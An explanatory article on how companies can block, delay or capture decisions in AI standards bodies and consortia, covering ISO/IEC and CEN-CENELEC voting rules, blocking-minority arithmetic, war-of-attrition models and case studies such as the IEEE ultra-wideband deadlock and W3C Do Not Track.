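# Blocking and capture in AI standards bodies and industry consortia

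## What do AI standards bodies decide, and who takes part?

A technical standard is a published document that gives many organisations the same definitions, methods or requirements. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions such as what counts as an AI system, how a company should manage the risks of the systems it sells, how a tester should measure a system's error rate, and what result is good enough. Committees write these standards, and many of their members work for companies whose products the standards will govern. These companies can try to block a rule they dislike or, over time, to steer the whole committee. The problem has become more important in AI because governments have begun to base laws on standards, and because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning their own standards authority.

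In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) found that committees had at first concentrated on terminology and on AI in general, and had more recently begun work on risk management. They had done little specifically for the most capable systems. The commercial stakes are highest in safety thresholds and testing rules for those systems.

### Standards bodies and consortia

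A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards under published rules that let a range of interests take part. A consortium is a group of organisations, mostly companies, that sets shared specifications or practices under rules it chooses. Fort observes that industry leads the work in both. Both aim for consensus, but they differ in who gets a vote and how.

In many consortia, a company's influence depends on what it pays. *Standards Governance Structures*, a chapter for lawyers who advise companies on standards, describes the usual membership tiers. Top-tier members pay the highest dues, sit on the governing body and approve specifications. Middle-tier members join the technical work but may have no vote on how the organisation runs, and observers mostly watch. Founders of smaller consortia sometimes hold permanent board seats.

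The following organisations matter most for AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO lists 2017 as its creation date and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as its secretariat. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations. Its main task, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, is to write standards that underpin EU legislation. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also writes AI standards, and Fort notes that the participants in this work come disproportionately from the United States. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, has no formal membership. Individuals take part and decide by "rough consensus" rather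 than by counting votes. The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to develop and share safety practices.

The NIST AI Consortium, the last of the six, fits neither definition neatly, because a government agency sets its terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it brought together more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety institute" from the name and widened the scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of US-developed technology. Some safety work continues, as one of the six task groups covers chemical and biological security. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, each must sign a research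 agreement, and members may publicly describe their role only in the agreement's wording. NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The consortium influences standards most directly through what NIST calls "zero drafts". These are early texts, as complete as the task group can make them, which then enter the private sector's standards process. A company that helps write one shapes the text before any standards body has opened a project.

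### From proposal to publication

Take an invented example in which several countries want an international standard requiring developers to give outside testers 30 days with a new model before releasing it. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a single rulebook for both organisations, sets out the steps this proposal would go through in SC 42. The rulebook took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and their joint committee had used, as ISO (2026) had told its committees it would.

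The national body that represents a country (such as ANSI for the United States or DIN for Germany) can propose a standard, but a company cannot do so itself. The committee's secretariat, another committee, senior officers of ISO or IEC, and outside organisations with the right kind of liaison status can also propose one. For SC 42, these outside organisations include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry association that builds AI benchmarks. The proposer nominates a project leader and should bring a first draft if it can.

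National bodies that participate actively in the committee then vote, normally over 12 weeks, on whether to start the work. A vote against counts only if it includes a written justification, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the justification is valid. Even a proposal with enough votes fails unless four or five of the countries in favour, depending on the size of the committee, name experts to do the work.

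A working group drafts the standard. National bodies and liaison organisations appoint its experts, most of whom serve in a personal capacity, though they may well be company employees. A convenor runs the group, a project leader is responsible for the draft, and a project editor, if the committee appoints one, updates the wording on the group's instructions. The editor has no formal power to decide anything, but early wording still matters because, according to *Standards Governance Structures*, later contributors tend to modify a first draft rather than replace it. If the first draft of a testing rule contains "30 days", the experts will argue about the number, whereas if it contains "adequate external testing", someone must first persuade the group to include a number.

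Once the working group agrees, the draft goes to the whole committee, which has between eight and 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. Its chair then decides whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, but not necessarily unanimity. The chair has no vote but holds a good deal of power, because the chair and the other committee officers judge whether an objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If they think it does not, they record it and carry on. If they think it does, the objector gets a hearing, an attempt in good faith to resolve the objection and a right of appeal, but cannot veto the draft.

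At this stage, each country's national body has one vote, whether or not it took part in the committee. The ballot lasts 12 weeks. If the text then needs technical changes, a final draft usually goes out for a second vote, which lasts six weeks. Approval requires a supermajority, a threshold above one half. A country that votes no must give technical reasons or its vote isn't counted, and a country may not vote yes on condition that the text changes. A country that likes the 30-day standard but dislikes one clause can therefore vote yes with a comment and hope the clause is changed, or vote no and risk the whole text being rejected.

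A text that passes goes to publication. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, although this deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months.

Companies have no vote in the international ballot, so a developer that wants to influence the result has to persuade national bodies. ISO and IEC expect those bodies to take account of all relevant interests at home, and many consult in public. For instance, the British body BSI invited comments on *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a JTC 21 proposal for a guide to the European AI standards. Readers sometimes have to pay for the draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard, was open to public comment until 20 April 2026 at a price from €149.80. Prices like that might be a burden for a small charity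 that wants to read a dozen drafts, though not for a frontier developer.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Published standards are voluntary, but according to Fort they become binding when policymakers reference them in regulation. The European Union has built this step into its AI Act. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards in support of the Act, according to the Council of the EU's timeline. The first standard they approved, EN 18286, covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. It is meant mainly for those that put high-risk systems on the market, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Besides companies, the participants included the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

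After the committee's members approve a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A European standard cited there is a harmonised standard, and following it creates a legal presumption of compliance. A provider may prove by other means that it meets the law, but it then gives up the presumption. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date of application for EN 18286. Members of CEN and CENELEC must also adopt a European standard as a national one without any alteration, as the cover of drafts such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states. The outcome of a company's dispute over wording in one committee therefore carries into the national standards of every member country.

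World Trade Organization rules give international standards special legal status, and governments are generally supposed to start from them when writing technical regulations.

Standards can also gain force without legislation, because a company that declines a voluntary standard can lose customers who require it. A ministry buying a chatbot can make conformity with a standard a condition of the tender. A bank can write the same standard into its contract with a model provider, which gives the bank a claim if the provider falls short. Auditors also need a fixed text to audit against, and certifiers already use ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, for this purpose.

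A standard's wording also affects rivals unequally. A rule requiring 30 days of outside testing would cost nothing to a developer that already gives testers six weeks, but a developer that gives them no time could lose up to a month of sales. Both therefore have a reason to send people to the meetings.

### Blocking, capture and ordinary commercial interest

Suppose a frontier developer opposes the 30-day rule because it releases models every few months and waiting costs it revenue. Its engineer tells the working group this and asks for ten days instead. She is arguing from ordinary commercial interest, meaning a cost or benefit that a proposal would bring a member, which the member states and argues as such. This is not improper. The committee can ask her for figures and weigh them against what testers would find in the extra 20 days.

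She might argue instead that leaving a model with outsiders for 30 days makes theft too likely. This is a technical objection if her employer is worried about theft. If her employer is worried about its launch schedule instead, it is a pretextual objection, meaning that the stated technical reason is not the member's reason for raising it. The term describes only the member's motive, not whether the objection is sound. The risk of theft may be real, and the committee has to address it regardless of who raised it or why.

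Members of a consortium can vote strategically, which means voting against their true preference to get a better result. Suppose a developer with a vote prefers a ten-day rule to a 30-day rule, and a 30-day rule to no rule. When the 30-day rule comes to a ballot, the developer may vote no in the hope that the drafters will come back with ten days. If the drafters give up instead, the developer is left with no rule, the outcome it likes least. A developer that prefers no rule to a 30-day rule would also vote no, but sincerely, so the ballots alone don't show which votes are strategic.

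Blocking means stopping, delaying or diluting a decision that most other members would accept. The developer blocks the testing rule if its efforts cause the ballot to fail, if it keeps the draft in dispute until the 36 months run out, or if it gets "30 days" changed to "a reasonable period". But if most other members also think 30 days is too long, the developer's opposition doesn't count as blocking.

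Capture is lasting control of a body's decisions by one interest, at the expense of the body's stated purpose. A committee whose stated purpose is public safety would look captured if developers' employees held the convenor's and editor's posts year after year and every text on testing suited the developers' release schedules. The defeat of a single testing rule would not amount to capture. Neither blocking nor capture requires bad faith. A company can block a rule for a reason it gives openly, and a committee can become captured simply because only one interest can afford to keep sending people.

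Excluding the companies would remove the conflict of interest, but also most of the knowledge. Outside testers can estimate how long their tests take, but the developer knows when a model stops changing before release, what access it can give without exposing the underlying files, and which safeguards will be running. Without developers, a committee could easily write a rule whose 30 days begin with a version of the model that no one will release. NIST asks organisations that join its consortium to contribute expertise, products, data or models, and few organisations other than the developers have all four for the most capable systems. Developers must also apply whatever the committee writes, and ISO and IEC treat consensus as a condition for standards that people will accept and widely use.

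## How many votes does it take to block a standard?

A group that wants to block a ballot can be much smaller than a majority. If members cast W votes and a proposal needs q in favour, the blocking minority is W − q + 1 votes, because that leaves only q − 1 in favour. With 30 votes, a simple majority requires 16 in favour, so 15 negative votes block the proposal. A two-thirds rule requires 20, so 11 negative votes block it. A 75% rule requires 23, because 22.5 rounds up, so eight negative votes are enough. Under a unanimity rule, a single negative vote blocks the proposal.

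This arithmetic matters only when committees count votes, and many of their decisions rest instead on a chair's judgement of consensus. When they do count votes, the result also depends on whose votes count and how abstentions are treated.

### The ISO and IEC ballot

ISO/IEC apply the same two conditions for approving a draft at the 12-week ballot and at the six-week ballot on the final text. At least two thirds of the votes from participating members (the national bodies that have signed up to work actively in the committee) must be in favour. No more than a quarter of all votes, including those of countries that took no part in the work, may be negative. If 30 countries vote on the invented standard that gives outside testers 30 days with a new model, eight negative votes (27%) are enough to block it, while seven (23%) are within the limit.

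If participating members cast all 30 votes, the two-thirds condition is redundant, because it would allow ten negative votes and the quarter rule allows only seven. The real threshold is therefore 75%. The two-thirds condition starts to matter when many of the votes come from countries outside the committee. If participating members cast only 18 of the 30 votes, 12 of them must be in favour. Seven participating members can then defeat the draft, even though seven is less than a quarter of the total.

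Abstentions do not count as votes, which helps a draft's opponents. Under the quarter rule, a draft needs at least three positive votes for every negative one, so seven negatives require 21 positives. A draft with 23 votes in favour and seven against passes. If three of its supporters abstain instead, it has only 20 in favour and fails, even though the number of votes against it has not changed. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when there is no consensus at home. A company that cannot persuade its national body to vote no might still help block the draft by keeping that body divided.

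Negative votes without technical comments don't count either. If one of eight opponents gives no technical reason, seven of the 29 remaining votes are negative, or 24%, and the draft passes. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee's manager must contact the country within two weeks, and any disagreement they cannot settle goes to the technical management board. A company that wants its country's negative vote to count therefore has to supply a technical argument, whatever its actual reason for opposing the draft.

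Blocking a new project takes more votes than blocking a finished draft. Only participating members vote on whether to start work, and the quarter rule does not apply, so if 30 of them vote, it takes 11 negative votes rather than eight. Opponents who lose the first vote can therefore try again two or three years later, when they need fewer votes. A failed ballot doesn't necessarily end the project. The committee can revise the draft and vote again, return it for another round of comments, turn it into a Technical Specification (a document for subjects still under development), or cancel it.

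The approval conditions set no minimum turnout. Instead, a participating member that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and it loses its status in the committee if it doesn't respond satisfactorily within four weeks. A member can avoid this by abstaining. No country can vote on another's behalf.

### Weighted votes in Europe

CEN and CENELEC give large countries more weight. Under the CEN-CENELEC internal regulations (2026), a draft put to CEN's members needs 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. If a draft fails this count, CEN separately counts the votes of its members from the European Economic Area, which are the national bodies of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. It adopts the draft if this second count meets the same two conditions.

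Opponents of an ordinary draft must therefore defeat it on both counts. Suppose all 34 of CEN's members vote and only Türkiye, Germany and the United Kingdom are against. They have 37.9% of the total population, so the draft fails the first count. But Germany, the only EEA member of the three, has just 18.3% of the EEA members' population, so the draft passes the second count and CEN adopts it. Blocking an ordinary draft takes at least four countries, such as Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which have 41.4% of the total population and 57.0% of the EEA members' population.

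The EEA count matters more for standards that the European Commission has requested, such as those for the AI Act. Since July 2023, EU law has reserved decisions on these standards to national bodies from the EEA (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* calls the result "double counting". CEN and CENELEC always make both counts, and passing the count of all members is not enough.

If only Germany, France and Italy oppose a draft, it passes the count of all members, where they have 33.6% of the population, but fails the count of EEA members, where they have 46.3%. If the Commission did not request the standard, the count of all members decides and the draft passes. If the Commission did request it, the result is "pending". The technical committee discusses it, then the technical board does, and if the board cannot agree, its EEA members take a final weighted vote. The three countries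 would presumably block the draft in that vote too, unless one of them had changed its position.

Votes from outside the EEA can't block a requested standard, because CEN adopts any draft that passes the EEA count. If a draft passes only that count, non-EEA countries that voted against it don't have to implement it. A company that wants to stop an AI Act standard therefore needs opposition inside the EEA, where the smallest blocking group has three members. For example, Germany, France and Austria could block a standard, with 35.3% between them.

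An abstention by a large country can have the same effect as a negative vote. Germany and France together have 33.3% of the EEA population, which is not enough to block a draft. If they vote against a draft and Poland abstains, Poland's population is excluded from the total, the opponents' share rises to 36.2%, and the draft fails the EEA count.

CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the weighted votes, with weights running from three for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the largest countries. For a requested standard, the EEA count is decisive. The 29 members in that count hold 333 weighted votes, so a draft needs 237 to pass and 97 are enough to block it. Germany, France and Italy together have 87, so they would need a fourth country with a weight of at least ten, such as Austria.

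The difference matters for AI because JTC 21 is a joint committee, so each of its drafts goes to either CEN or CENELEC and is voted on under that organisation's rules. The committee can move a draft to the other organisation by a simple majority if it considers that the content belongs there. For a requested standard, a simple majority can therefore turn a ballot that three large countries could block into one that takes four to block, although the regulations don't list this as a reason for moving a draft.

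A failed vote at the enquiry stage, when the public also comments, is less of an obstacle in CEN and CENELEC than in ISO. An ISO draft that fails its first ballot needs another ballot or another round of comments before it can reach the final vote. In CEN and CENELEC, the committee can review the comments, prepare a final text and go straight to the final vote. It may instead hold a second enquiry, but if that shows no prospect of consensus, it cannot hold a third and must consider abandoning the project or publishing the text as another kind of document. For an AI Act standard, either outcome would mean that the text could not give companies the presumption of compliance.

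### Turnout and the right to vote

If a ballot has a quorum, or minimum turnout, opponents can also block a draft by not voting. An IEEE ballot requires at least 75% of voters to return their ballots and at least 75% of the returned ballots to approve, according to doc.surf's *IEEE Standards Association*, which is not an IEEE publication. In a ballot group of 100 people, if 57 vote yes and 18 vote no, turnout is exactly 75%, approval is 76%, and the draft passes. If the 18 opponents do not return their ballots, turnout drops to 57% and the draft fails.

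The Open Group, a consortium that writes standards for business computing, has no quorum, so opponents gain nothing by staying away from a vote. Its *Guidance on Decision-Making* requires members to seek consensus before any vote. Each company then gets one vote, and approval takes 75% of the votes, ignoring abstentions. With 30 companies voting, eight negative votes block a standard, the same number as in ISO. When turnout is low, fewer companies are needed to block, and if only three vote, any one of them can do it.

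How easily one company can block a standard also depends on whether votes belong to companies or to people. IEEE allows both. The procedures of IEEE PCIC (2025), a committee that serves the petroleum and chemical industry, distinguish between an "entity process", in which organisations take part directly, and an "individual process", in which they take part indirectly. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires every standards committee to have written procedures that the association's standards board has accepted. If 30 companies vote and approval requires 75%, a developer needs seven allies to block a standard. If 30 individuals vote, it needs no allies when eight of them are its employees and no rule on balance limits their share. Giving each company one vote prevents this, but it also gives a start-up with ten staff the same vote as Google.

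### A consortium with 15 votes

In an invented AI consortium, three founders hold three votes each and six other members hold one vote each, for a total of 15 votes. The board puts the 30-day testing rule to a ballot, and every member votes yes or no.

At a quota of eight, a simple majority, the founders can pass anything with their own nine votes. At a quota of 12, they also need three of the six members. Four negative votes then block, so one founder and one member can stop any proposal. At a quota of 13, three negative votes block, so each founder has a veto.

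In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed two ways to measure this change. A voter's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations of yes and no votes that would fail if that voter alone switched to no. A voter's power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that would pass if that voter alone switched to yes.

Nine voters can divide in 2⁹ = 512 ways. At a quota of eight, the passing combinations are these:

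- All three founders vote yes. They have nine votes already, so all 64 combinations of the six members pass.
- Two founders vote yes, which can happen in three ways. They have six votes and need at least two members, which rules out seven of the 64 combinations and leaves 57. Three times 57 is 171.
- One founder votes yes, again in three ways. It has three votes and needs five or six members, which gives seven combinations. Three times seven is 21.

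That makes 256 combinations that pass and 256 that fail. A founder's three votes are decisive when the other yes votes total five, six or seven. If neither of the other founders votes yes, five or six members must do so, which gives seven combinations. If one of the other founders votes yes, two, three or four members must join, which gives 50 combinations for each of the two founders, or 100 in all. If both vote yes, at most one member can, which gives seven. The total is 114, so the founder's power to prevent is 114/256, or 0.45. Its power to initiate is the same, because each passing combination that depends on the founder's yes has a failing counterpart in which only the founder's vote differs.

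At a quota of 12, far fewer combinations pass. If all three founders vote yes, they need at least three members, which gives 42 combinations. If only two founders vote yes, they need all six members, which gives three. In total, 45 combinations pass and 467 fail. A given founder is decisive in 43 of the 45. It is not decisive when all nine vote yes, because the others have 12 votes without it, or when the other two founders and all six members pass the proposal over its opposition. Its power to prevent rises to 43/45, or 0.96, and its power to initiate falls to 43/467, or 0.09.

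| Quota | Negative votes that block | Combinations that pass | Founder: prevent | Founder: initiate | Member: prevent | Member: initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 256 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 4 | 45 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 3 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

A higher threshold protects the consortium against capture but makes blocking easier. At a quota of eight, the founders can write every rule to suit themselves. At 12 they cannot, but a founder that dislikes the testing rule needs only one ally to block it. A high threshold benefits more than the founders, because the small members also gain power, though more to block rules than to pass them.

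Coleman's measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Founders that sell similar products will often vote alike. If the three always vote together, they amount to one voter with nine votes. At a quota of eight, their powers to prevent and to initiate are both 1. At 12, their power to prevent is still 1, and their power to initiate falls only to 0.49 (42 of the 86 failing combinations). The higher threshold therefore protects the other members much less well when the founders act together. Voting records are needed to check whether members of a real body vote this way. Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, recommends that standards bodies publish more data on votes, proposals and levels of contribution.

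The protection also depends on which rules already exist. Suppose the founders passed a weak testing rule when the quota was 8 votes, and the consortium then raised the quota to 12. If two founders and five members later want to replace the rule, they have 11 votes. That would have been enough under the old quota, but now one founder and one member can keep the weak rule in force.

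## Why can a member gain by delaying a standard?

A company that can't find enough negative votes to block a draft can still slow it down. Answering comments and trying to resolve objections, as ISO and IEC require, takes time even if the objector loses. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, quote a 2004 account by Davies, who wrote that one vocal person or a small group could hold up an IETF working group, and that the IETF had no effective way to deal with such a person while still hearing people who had a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

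Most simply, a company that delays a standard can keep selling products that the standard would restrict. Suppose the 30-day testing rule would cost a developer that releases four models a year $5 million in lost sales per model. Each year of delay is then worth $20 million to the developer. Taking part in the meetings costs far less. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company that uses standards spends about $50,000 a year on each standards body, including salaries, travel and fees.

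Delay can also keep a rival's design out of the market, or at least out of the standard. If a committee adopts a design that one company is ready to ship, that company is the only seller while the others rebuild their products. Prolonging the debate gives the others more time to catch up.

A member can also use delay to win concessions. If the other members need a standard soon, they may, for example, accept 20 days of testing instead of 30 to end the argument. Delay also gives the member time to take the matter to a friendlier body.

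### A war of attrition

In 1988 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. In a simple version, two members each have a proposal. Both would rather have the other's proposal than no standard, but each gains D more if its own wins. Waiting costs each of them c a month in meeting expenses and lost sales of products that depend on the standard. They can't merge the proposals, and neither can pay the other to give in.

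If one member planned to concede in March and the other knew it, the other would wait until March, so the first might as well concede today and save the money. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both members follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing it, each therefore concedes at random, at a constant rate λ. Holding out for a short time dt costs c·dt. The other member concedes in that time with probability λ·dt, which brings a gain of D. A member is willing to leave the timing to chance only if the cost equals the expected gain, so λD = c and λ = c/D. Since either member may concede, the contest ends at a rate of 2c/D, and the expected delay is D/(2c).

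If D is $40 million and c is $2 million, each member has about a 5% chance of conceding in any month, and the expected delay is 10 months. If D rises to $120 million, the expected delay is 30 months, and there is a 30% chance that neither member has conceded after three years.

On average, the members spend as much on waiting as they stand to gain. In the 10-month case, each spends an expected $20 million for an even chance of gaining $40 million. A coin toss on the first day would give them the same chance at no cost. According to Farrell and Simcoe, an immediate random choice is also better in Farrell and Saloner's model when the two sides are alike. The model still predicts that a committee is more likely to reach a common standard than companies acting separately in the market. Reducing c to $1 million doesn't reduce the expected spending, because the expected delay doubles to 20 months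 and each member still spends $20 million.

In another equilibrium, one member concedes at once because it expects the other never to concede. Farrell and Simcoe think this may fit an industry with an obvious leader, such as, perhaps, computing when IBM dominated it.

The result is very different if one member profits while there is no standard. That member loses nothing by waiting, so it never concedes. A rival that knows this should accept the member's proposal immediately, since waiting will gain it nothing. But the member may not want any standard, and then the rival has nothing useful to accept. Farrell and Simcoe exclude this possibility by assuming that both members prefer either proposal to none. The assumption is reasonable for radio protocols, because devices that can't connect to each other are hard to sell. It is much less reasonable for AI safety, because a developer can sell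 a model without a testing standard unless its customers or a regulator insist on one.

### Commercial conflict at the IETF

Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) used the IETF's public archives to test whether commercial conflict slows standards down. IETF working groups received 3,521 drafts between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe analysed the 2,601 that had at least one revision. The internet became more commercial in those years, and the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average.

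Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group by its "suit-share", the percentage of senders' e-mail domains on the group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net in the year before a draft arrived. A high share suggests that companies expect the group's decisions to affect their products.

But groups with many companies might also work on harder technology, which would take longer. To allow for this, Simcoe compared two kinds of document that go through the same publication process. The IETF endorses its standards but not the informational and experimental documents it also publishes, so companies have little reason to fight over those. A difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both kinds, whereas a fight over the endorsement should delay only the standards.

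The main estimate uses 773 standards and 393 other documents. Each extra percentage point of suit-share widened the gap in publication time between standards and the other documents by 7.8 days. The average share rose by 30 points over the period, so Simcoe concludes that commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard. The effect was largest in areas where new products were appearing fastest. The gap was also about five months wider for drafts with an academic or non-profit author. Simcoe suggests these authors had less to offer companies in a compromise, such as patent licences or support for another standard.

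The eight-month estimate is uncertain. In the main estimate, each extra point of suit-share was associated with 4.5 more days for a standard and 3.3 fewer days for the other documents. Over 40% of the effect therefore comes from the other documents getting faster, which counts as delay only if standards would also have sped up without conflict. Simcoe's alternative estimates range from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly four to 12 months for a 30-point rise. All of these are positive, so the evidence for a link between commercial interest and delay is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

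E-mail addresses also don't show who objected or why, so a company stalling for time would look the same in these data as one that honestly prefers its own design. And because IETF standards make products work together, most participants presumably wanted some standard. The study therefore can't show how long a member would hold out if it wanted none.

### The ultra-wideband deadlock

In December 2002 the IEEE approved project 802.15.3a, for a short-range radio link fast enough to carry several high-definition video streams. The link would use ultra-wideband, which spreads a weak signal across a wide range of frequencies. Two incompatible designs remained after the early rounds. According to eWeek, an Intel-led alliance backed MB-OFDM and Freescale Semiconductor backed DS-UWB.

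*Orlando Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2004) records the votes of March 2004. On 15 March the group voted 62 to 54, with one abstention, against setting up a committee to examine a compromise based on a common signalling mode, which would have let devices of both kinds communicate. The next day MB-OFDM beat DS-UWB by 82 votes to 53, with eight abstentions. It then needed 75% in a confirmation vote and got 63%, with 85 in favour, 50 against and seven abstaining. Of the 135 votes cast for or against, 34 against would have been enough to block it.

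By January 2005 the two sides had switched roles. DS-UWB was now waiting for confirmation, and its supporters were answering written objections from people who had voted no (Wineinger, 2005, *Monterey Meeting Minutes*). The chair, Bob Heile, kept the ballots anonymous, partly because of what he called "block voting". On 19 January 2006 the task group voted to disband, with 94.7% in favour (Microwave Journal, *UWB Standardization Collapses*). In *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, an e-mail to IEEE staff, Heile (2006) explained that one alliance, which he did not name, had been willing to accept a joint proposal, while the other had not and had enough votes to block progress.

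Delay was probably a by-product of this dispute, not its aim. Both sides wanted to sell chips, and Microwave Journal warned that the lack of a standard could shrink the market for both. The opponents of MB-OFDM also had a verifiable reason to object. The US Federal Communications Commission had not yet decided whether the design's frequency hopping complied with its rules, and an unfavourable decision would have forced a cut in power that sharply reduced the range. Many opponents listed changes that would win their vote. Several submitted identical paragraphs, so they had probably coordinated, but they could still have shared a genuine concern.

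The DS-UWB side claimed to have working chips already, so it had less to lose if there was no standard. But in March 2004 several of its supporters also asked for a standard that included both designs, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stall.

The groups working on the 802.11n Wi-Fi standard did compromise at the same IEEE meeting in January 2006, where they unanimously agreed on a joint draft, according to Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). But many outsiders complained that an Intel-led consortium had delayed a draft by two months for little apparent reason.

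### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, had a different kind of deadlock. Popular browsers could already send websites a signal that a user didn't want to be tracked, but companies and privacy groups disagreed about what a website should do in response. The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group tried to settle this.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, proposed its own text, which would have limited how long companies could keep the exact addresses of pages a user had visited but let them continue collecting general interests such as "interested in travel", according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). Advertisers could also have kept showing users ads based on sites they had visited earlier, Computerworld's *W3C rejects ad industry attempt to hijack do not track specs* reported.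 The working group rejected this text on 16 July 2013, after nearly two years and eight face-to-face meetings, and continued with its own draft. W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* noted that consensus did not require unanimity.

On 17 September the alliance withdrew from the working group. Mastria (2013), writing for the alliance, said that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution and would convene its own forum. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in a poll of the working group that October, 16 members supported the proposed plan for continuing, 26 opposed it and about 66 didn't vote. *Do-Not-Track Group's Future Still Unclear After Survey* (Grande, 2013) reported that none of the poll's five options had overwhelming support.

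Unlike the chipmakers, the advertisers could keep running a profitable business without a standard. The consumer group CDD alleged that the alliance's opposition was one of the main reasons the process had stalled. The timing of the alliance's proposal also fits the model. Perkins Coie says the alliance made it in response to growing use of the Do Not Track signal, so the advertisers offered a concession when waiting had begun to look less attractive.

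They had a clear incentive to delay, but none of this proves that they wanted delay for its own sake. The two sides disagreed about the definition of tracking itself, and the alliance proposed a detailed alternative. It also left after losing, whereas an organisation that only wanted to waste time could have stayed and kept objecting.

### Moving to another body

After the alliance left the W3C working group, some of the trade associations on its board stayed, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The advertising industry could therefore develop its own rules outside the group while arguing against stricter ones inside it. The ultra-wideband dispute also spread beyond its original committee when the Intel-led alliance turned to a European industry body in August 2005, five months before the IEEE group disbanded.

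In 2006 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled how companies choose between standards bodies. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise it, a company picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users to adopt its technology. Users will ignore approval from a body that approves anything. A company's threat to leave is therefore strongest when it has another respected body to go to. A developer that expected to lose on the 30-day rule in SC 42 could propose a weaker rule in a well-known consortium, then ask SC 42 to wait for the outcome.

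*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Delimatsis, Kanevskaia and Verghese, 2019) identifies three options for a dissatisfied member: leaving the standards body, going to court, or trying to change the body from inside. A member can combine them. The paper also describes a case in which delay was the aim. Members of a pre-insulated pipe cartel set up a private body to write standards that would hold back cheaper new methods. The European Commission fined them, and their appeals failed.

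### When delay is useful

Delay gives a minority time to show that the majority is wrong. If a simple majority had been enough in March 2004, the IEEE group would have confirmed MB-OFDM before anyone knew whether US rules allowed it to work at full power.

Delay can also help a committee choose the better proposal. In Farrell and Simcoe's version of the war of attrition, each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. A sponsor with a good proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal wins. If the difference between the winner's gain and the loser's triples while the loser's gain stays the same, the wait triples too, but the committee ends up with the same proposal.

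Suppose the quality of each proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The table below applies Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to this invented case. Each score is the average quality of the winning proposal, reduced for the time the sponsors lost. A committee that always picked the better proposal immediately would score 0.67.

| Winner's gain | Argue until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Argue for a while, then toss a coin |
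|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the loser's | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Four times the loser's | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Arguing to the end is slightly better than tossing a coin when the winner gains twice as much, but clearly worse when it gains four times as much. In both cases, the best result comes from letting a neutral member end the argument at the right moment, even though this member knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. That moment comes when the sponsors of the weakest proposals have conceded, because further delay then does more harm than good. The weakest proposals are those below one third in quality in the first case and below one seventh in the second.

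In Simcoe's model, members also have a reason to wait because engineers can improve their designs while the committee argues. Delay becomes excessive only if members disagree about who should benefit and find it costly to compensate one another. The evidence that waiting improved IETF standards is weak. In earlier drafts of the study, Simcoe found that slower standards received more citations, but important standards may attract both more citations and longer arguments.

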